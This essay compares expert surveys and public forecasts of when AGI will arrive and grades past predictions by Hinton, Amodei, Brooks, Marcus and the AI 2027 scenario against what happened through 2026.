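LeCun, Byrnes and Christiano have all worked on AI for years and still disagree about it, so quoting eminent people doesn't settle much. A survey of hundreds of researchers covers a wider range of opinion, and comparing old forecasts with what happened shows who has been right so far.

### What the surveys asked

People who think AGI is far off often cite a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, its survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. Of all respondents, 76% said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

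This question is about a method and gives no date. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts by 2030 but thinks today's models learn badly, so even he could answer "unlikely." "Current approaches" is also vague. In early 2025, large-scale training by reward was only months old, and respondents may have differed on whether it counted as current.

AI Impacts does ask for dates, and in December 2024 it emailed its survey to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 people in the analysis, and that the results came out only in September 2026. Respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 2042. The wording has hardly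 changed since 2016, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) specifies that the question is about feasibility, not adoption.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, executives, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked both groups how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047.

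The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panel's next two survey waves covered the risks and benefits of AI.

Anyone can make a prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus. As of 26 July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters there put the arrival of the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To count, a single system must pass a long conversation test, do well in exams and programming, and be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The forecast for a question with weaker criteria, which don't require a robot, was August 2028.

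| Who answered | What has to happen | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals at desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |
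| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes all the tests, including the model car | October 2032 |

### Why the dates differ

The definitions explain less of the difference between these dates than one would expect. AI Impacts' milestone covers "every task", including plumbing and surgery, so it is harder to reach than the institute's, which covers only desk work. But AI Impacts' date is eight years earlier. The Metaculus question also requires some physical skill, and its date is earlier still. Different people answered these questions, and many of them may have given a general impression of when "AGI" will arrive rather than working through the definition.

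AI Impacts' own two dates are even harder to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. Portfolio says that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. This gap is much wider than the gap between any two of the surveys, so a difference of ten years between surveys may mean very little.

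The condition "if before 2100" matters too. The institute's experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, all on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a rough overall forecast:

chance of AGI by 2039 = 0.8 × 25% = 20%

chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.8 × 50% = 40%

chance of AGI by 2065 = 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050. These experts still gave it about a 20% chance of arriving within 13 years.

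AI Impacts' respondents also replied before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The survey's 50% date was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, and a survey today might well give an earlier one. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

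A forecast with a late median date can still include some chance of an early arrival. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecast from the 2023 round gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer in 2024 was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

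### How AI 2027 has done so far

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario that describes a rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 and includes numerical predictions that can be checked. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress overall had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

One of the worst results was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and the authors predicted 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%. In simplified form,

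pace = actual gain ÷ predicted gain = 2.5 ÷ 13 = 19%

OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

The total of 65% depends on the grading method. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but computing power then gets nearly half the weight, because it is the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions. For time horizons, the pace is 104% when compared with a typical run of the authors' model and 66% when compared with the graph they published, which contained an error. The authors also graded their own work, although they published the details.

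If everything in the scenario took 1 ÷ 0.65 times as long, the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would become

21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months after publication, or December 2027

The same method moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

More recent evidence supports the AI 2027 scenario better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

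The grading mostly tests the early part of the scenario. AI 2027 could be right about revenue and coding agents in 2025 and still be wrong about superintelligence, which requires AI to speed up its own development much more. In early 2026 that speedup was also behind the scenario's pace, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. They have since raised both that estimate and their forecasts in response to METR's November report.

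### Radiologists and programmers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. In 2025, American programmes offered a record number of radiology training posts, about 1,200.

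Hinton had predicted both that software would get better at reading scans and that hospitals would therefore not need new radiologists. Software has since become very good at reading some kinds of scans. The second prediction assumed that reading scans was nearly the whole job, but radiologists also decide which scans to do, discuss results with other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is fair for the first prediction but not for his advice about training radiologists, because hospitals need someone to do the whole job.

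Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the 90% forecast as a miss. Anthropic's figures for its own code are closer to his forecast. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic later gave a lower figure, saying that AI wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026.

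Even at a company that makes coding tools, the published share was apparently still below 90% eight months after the longer of Amodei's two deadlines. He was wrong about the date but much less wrong about the direction, since Anthropic says the share was in the low single figures before February 2025. Someone who dismissed his forecast as hype would probably have guessed far too low.

AI can write most of the code without doing most of the programming job. Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. METR's interviews at Anthropic suggest that AI still mostly assists people, at least in research.

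AI Forecast Ledger lists 11 prominent forecasts about AI, of which five had been settled by September 2026. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be bold, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often optimists are right.

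### The sceptics' record

Rodney Brooks has kept one of the most careful records of his own predictions of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every January since. He predicted that generally available dexterous robot hands and an AI system with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse would come no earlier than 2030, and a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048.

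These predictions have held up so far, and the robots that squeeze pen caps out of reach support the last one. But a prediction that something will come "no earlier than" a certain year can be proved wrong only if somebody builds it before then, so years of correct grades are weaker evidence than they look.

Brooks was too pessimistic about at least one kind of machine. He put a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted part of a major US city, no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened something very close to this to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. (Brooks points out that people help Waymo's cars remotely, which is a reasonable objection to calling them fully driverless, but passengers can use the service without waiting for 2032.)

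Brooks has also influenced how other researchers discuss the subject. Inside Telecom's *We're Taking the Wrong Road to Human-Like AI, Experts Say* reports that he chaired the part of the AAAI panel on public perceptions of AI. His long record of spotting hype is relevant to that role, but the panel's survey is still not a forecast.

Gary Marcus's record is harder to grade because his best-known claims often describe flaws in LLMs and give no date. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning has since improved a great deal, though some of the faults he described, such as made-up facts, remain.

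Marcus has also made some testable predictions. One concerns ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, chose for a bet on AI progress. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, so the bet is still open. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and learning almost any new video game within hours. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He was probably right, because several of them were clearly beyond that year's models.

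Marcus did much worse on mathematics. Todd says that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the recent progress, and that Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Within about 15 months of that forecast, AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other open problems.

### What most experts missed

Marcus was not alone. According to Todd, respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. This also contradicts the survey's main result, that machines could do every task better than people by 2042. Those tasks include mathematics, so the easier milestone has the later date.

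The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a better forecast, but it still expected progress to be slower than it was. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of successful technical checks of that proof by 27 November, although the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had not yet recognised it.

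*2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau, an optimist, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. He was off by about nine months, compared with about 28 years for the survey's median forecast of the same milestone.

AI systems had already surprised the experts by performing at gold-medal level in the mathematical olympiad in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that, in its 2022 survey of 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, the experts gave this result an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

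Benchmark scores show a similar pattern. Todd joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% a year before that and 94% by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

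Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress. In a separate survey about 2025, which the AI Futures Project cites, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. However, they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

The institute's experts may have gone wrong in forecasting time horizons. In April 2026 the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030, which means the horizon would slightly more than double in eight months, then take at least three more years to do so again. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes on METR's chart on 8 May, before the survey closed. The measurements so far showed no sign of a sharp slowdown, though one is possible.

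### Ability and use

Forecasters can be wrong about what AI can do or about how soon people will use it, and the two kinds of mistake have different causes.

| Forecast | Mainly about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 2022: 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Ability | It happened in 2025 |
| AI Impacts' respondents: famous maths problem in about 2054 | Ability | It apparently happened in 2026 |
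| Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Ability | Missed |
| Hinton: stop training radiologists | Use | Record number of posts in 2025 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Use | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 | Use, and ability to do whole jobs | AI Forecast Ledger counts it as a miss |

The optimists in the table mostly expected people to use AI sooner than they did, and the experts mostly underestimated what AI could do in mathematics. This helps explain why each side thinks the record supports it. Those who think AGI is far off look at how much hospitals and offices use AI, while those who expect it soon look at test scores.

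But slow adoption doesn't explain every miss. Agents in 2025 were unreliable, so companies had good reason not to give them whole jobs. Some forecasts of adoption were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd says they had reached $100 billion by July. Despite this growth, AI had not yet had a large effect on employment or the size of the economy, which is what Todd and most others had predicted.

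Mistakes about AI's abilities matter more to the takeover argument than mistakes about adoption, because AI companies can use their own systems without waiting for customers. The slow change in radiology is therefore not much evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research.

### From short forecasts to AGI

Someone who predicted a benchmark score well may know a lot about benchmarks without knowing anything useful about AGI. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. The surprising scores of 2026 are therefore some evidence in favour of forecasters who expect AGI early.

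Whether a high test score should change a sceptic's mind depends on why the sceptic expected AGI to be late. One sceptic might expect test scores to rise slowly, while another expects them to rise quickly but thinks they measure the wrong thing. A score of 94% on FrontierMath should change the first sceptic's mind, but it is what the second one expected. Epoch AI says this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and the researchers at the company Mechanize, who expect AGI later.

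The second sceptic still needs another measure that could prove her wrong, and Ramez Naam offers one in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that it can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, the length of the tasks that AI could do at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied. This objection is stronger than a general complaint about benchmarks because later data could show the gap closing. But the data cover only a few months and leave out Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures and where METR found the acceleration.

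Several correct forecasts can also be weaker evidence than they seem. The same few models set the records in mathematics, coding and games, so scores in these areas tend to rise together. Someone who expected rapid progress in general could be right about ten benchmarks because of one good judgement. So could a sceptic who correctly predicted that ten new products would disappoint.

Some forecasts can't be graded because their key terms are undefined. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI. The same report graded its ten predictions from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong. The AGI prediction can't be graded properly, because almost any outcome in 2027 would satisfy some definition of AGI and fail another.
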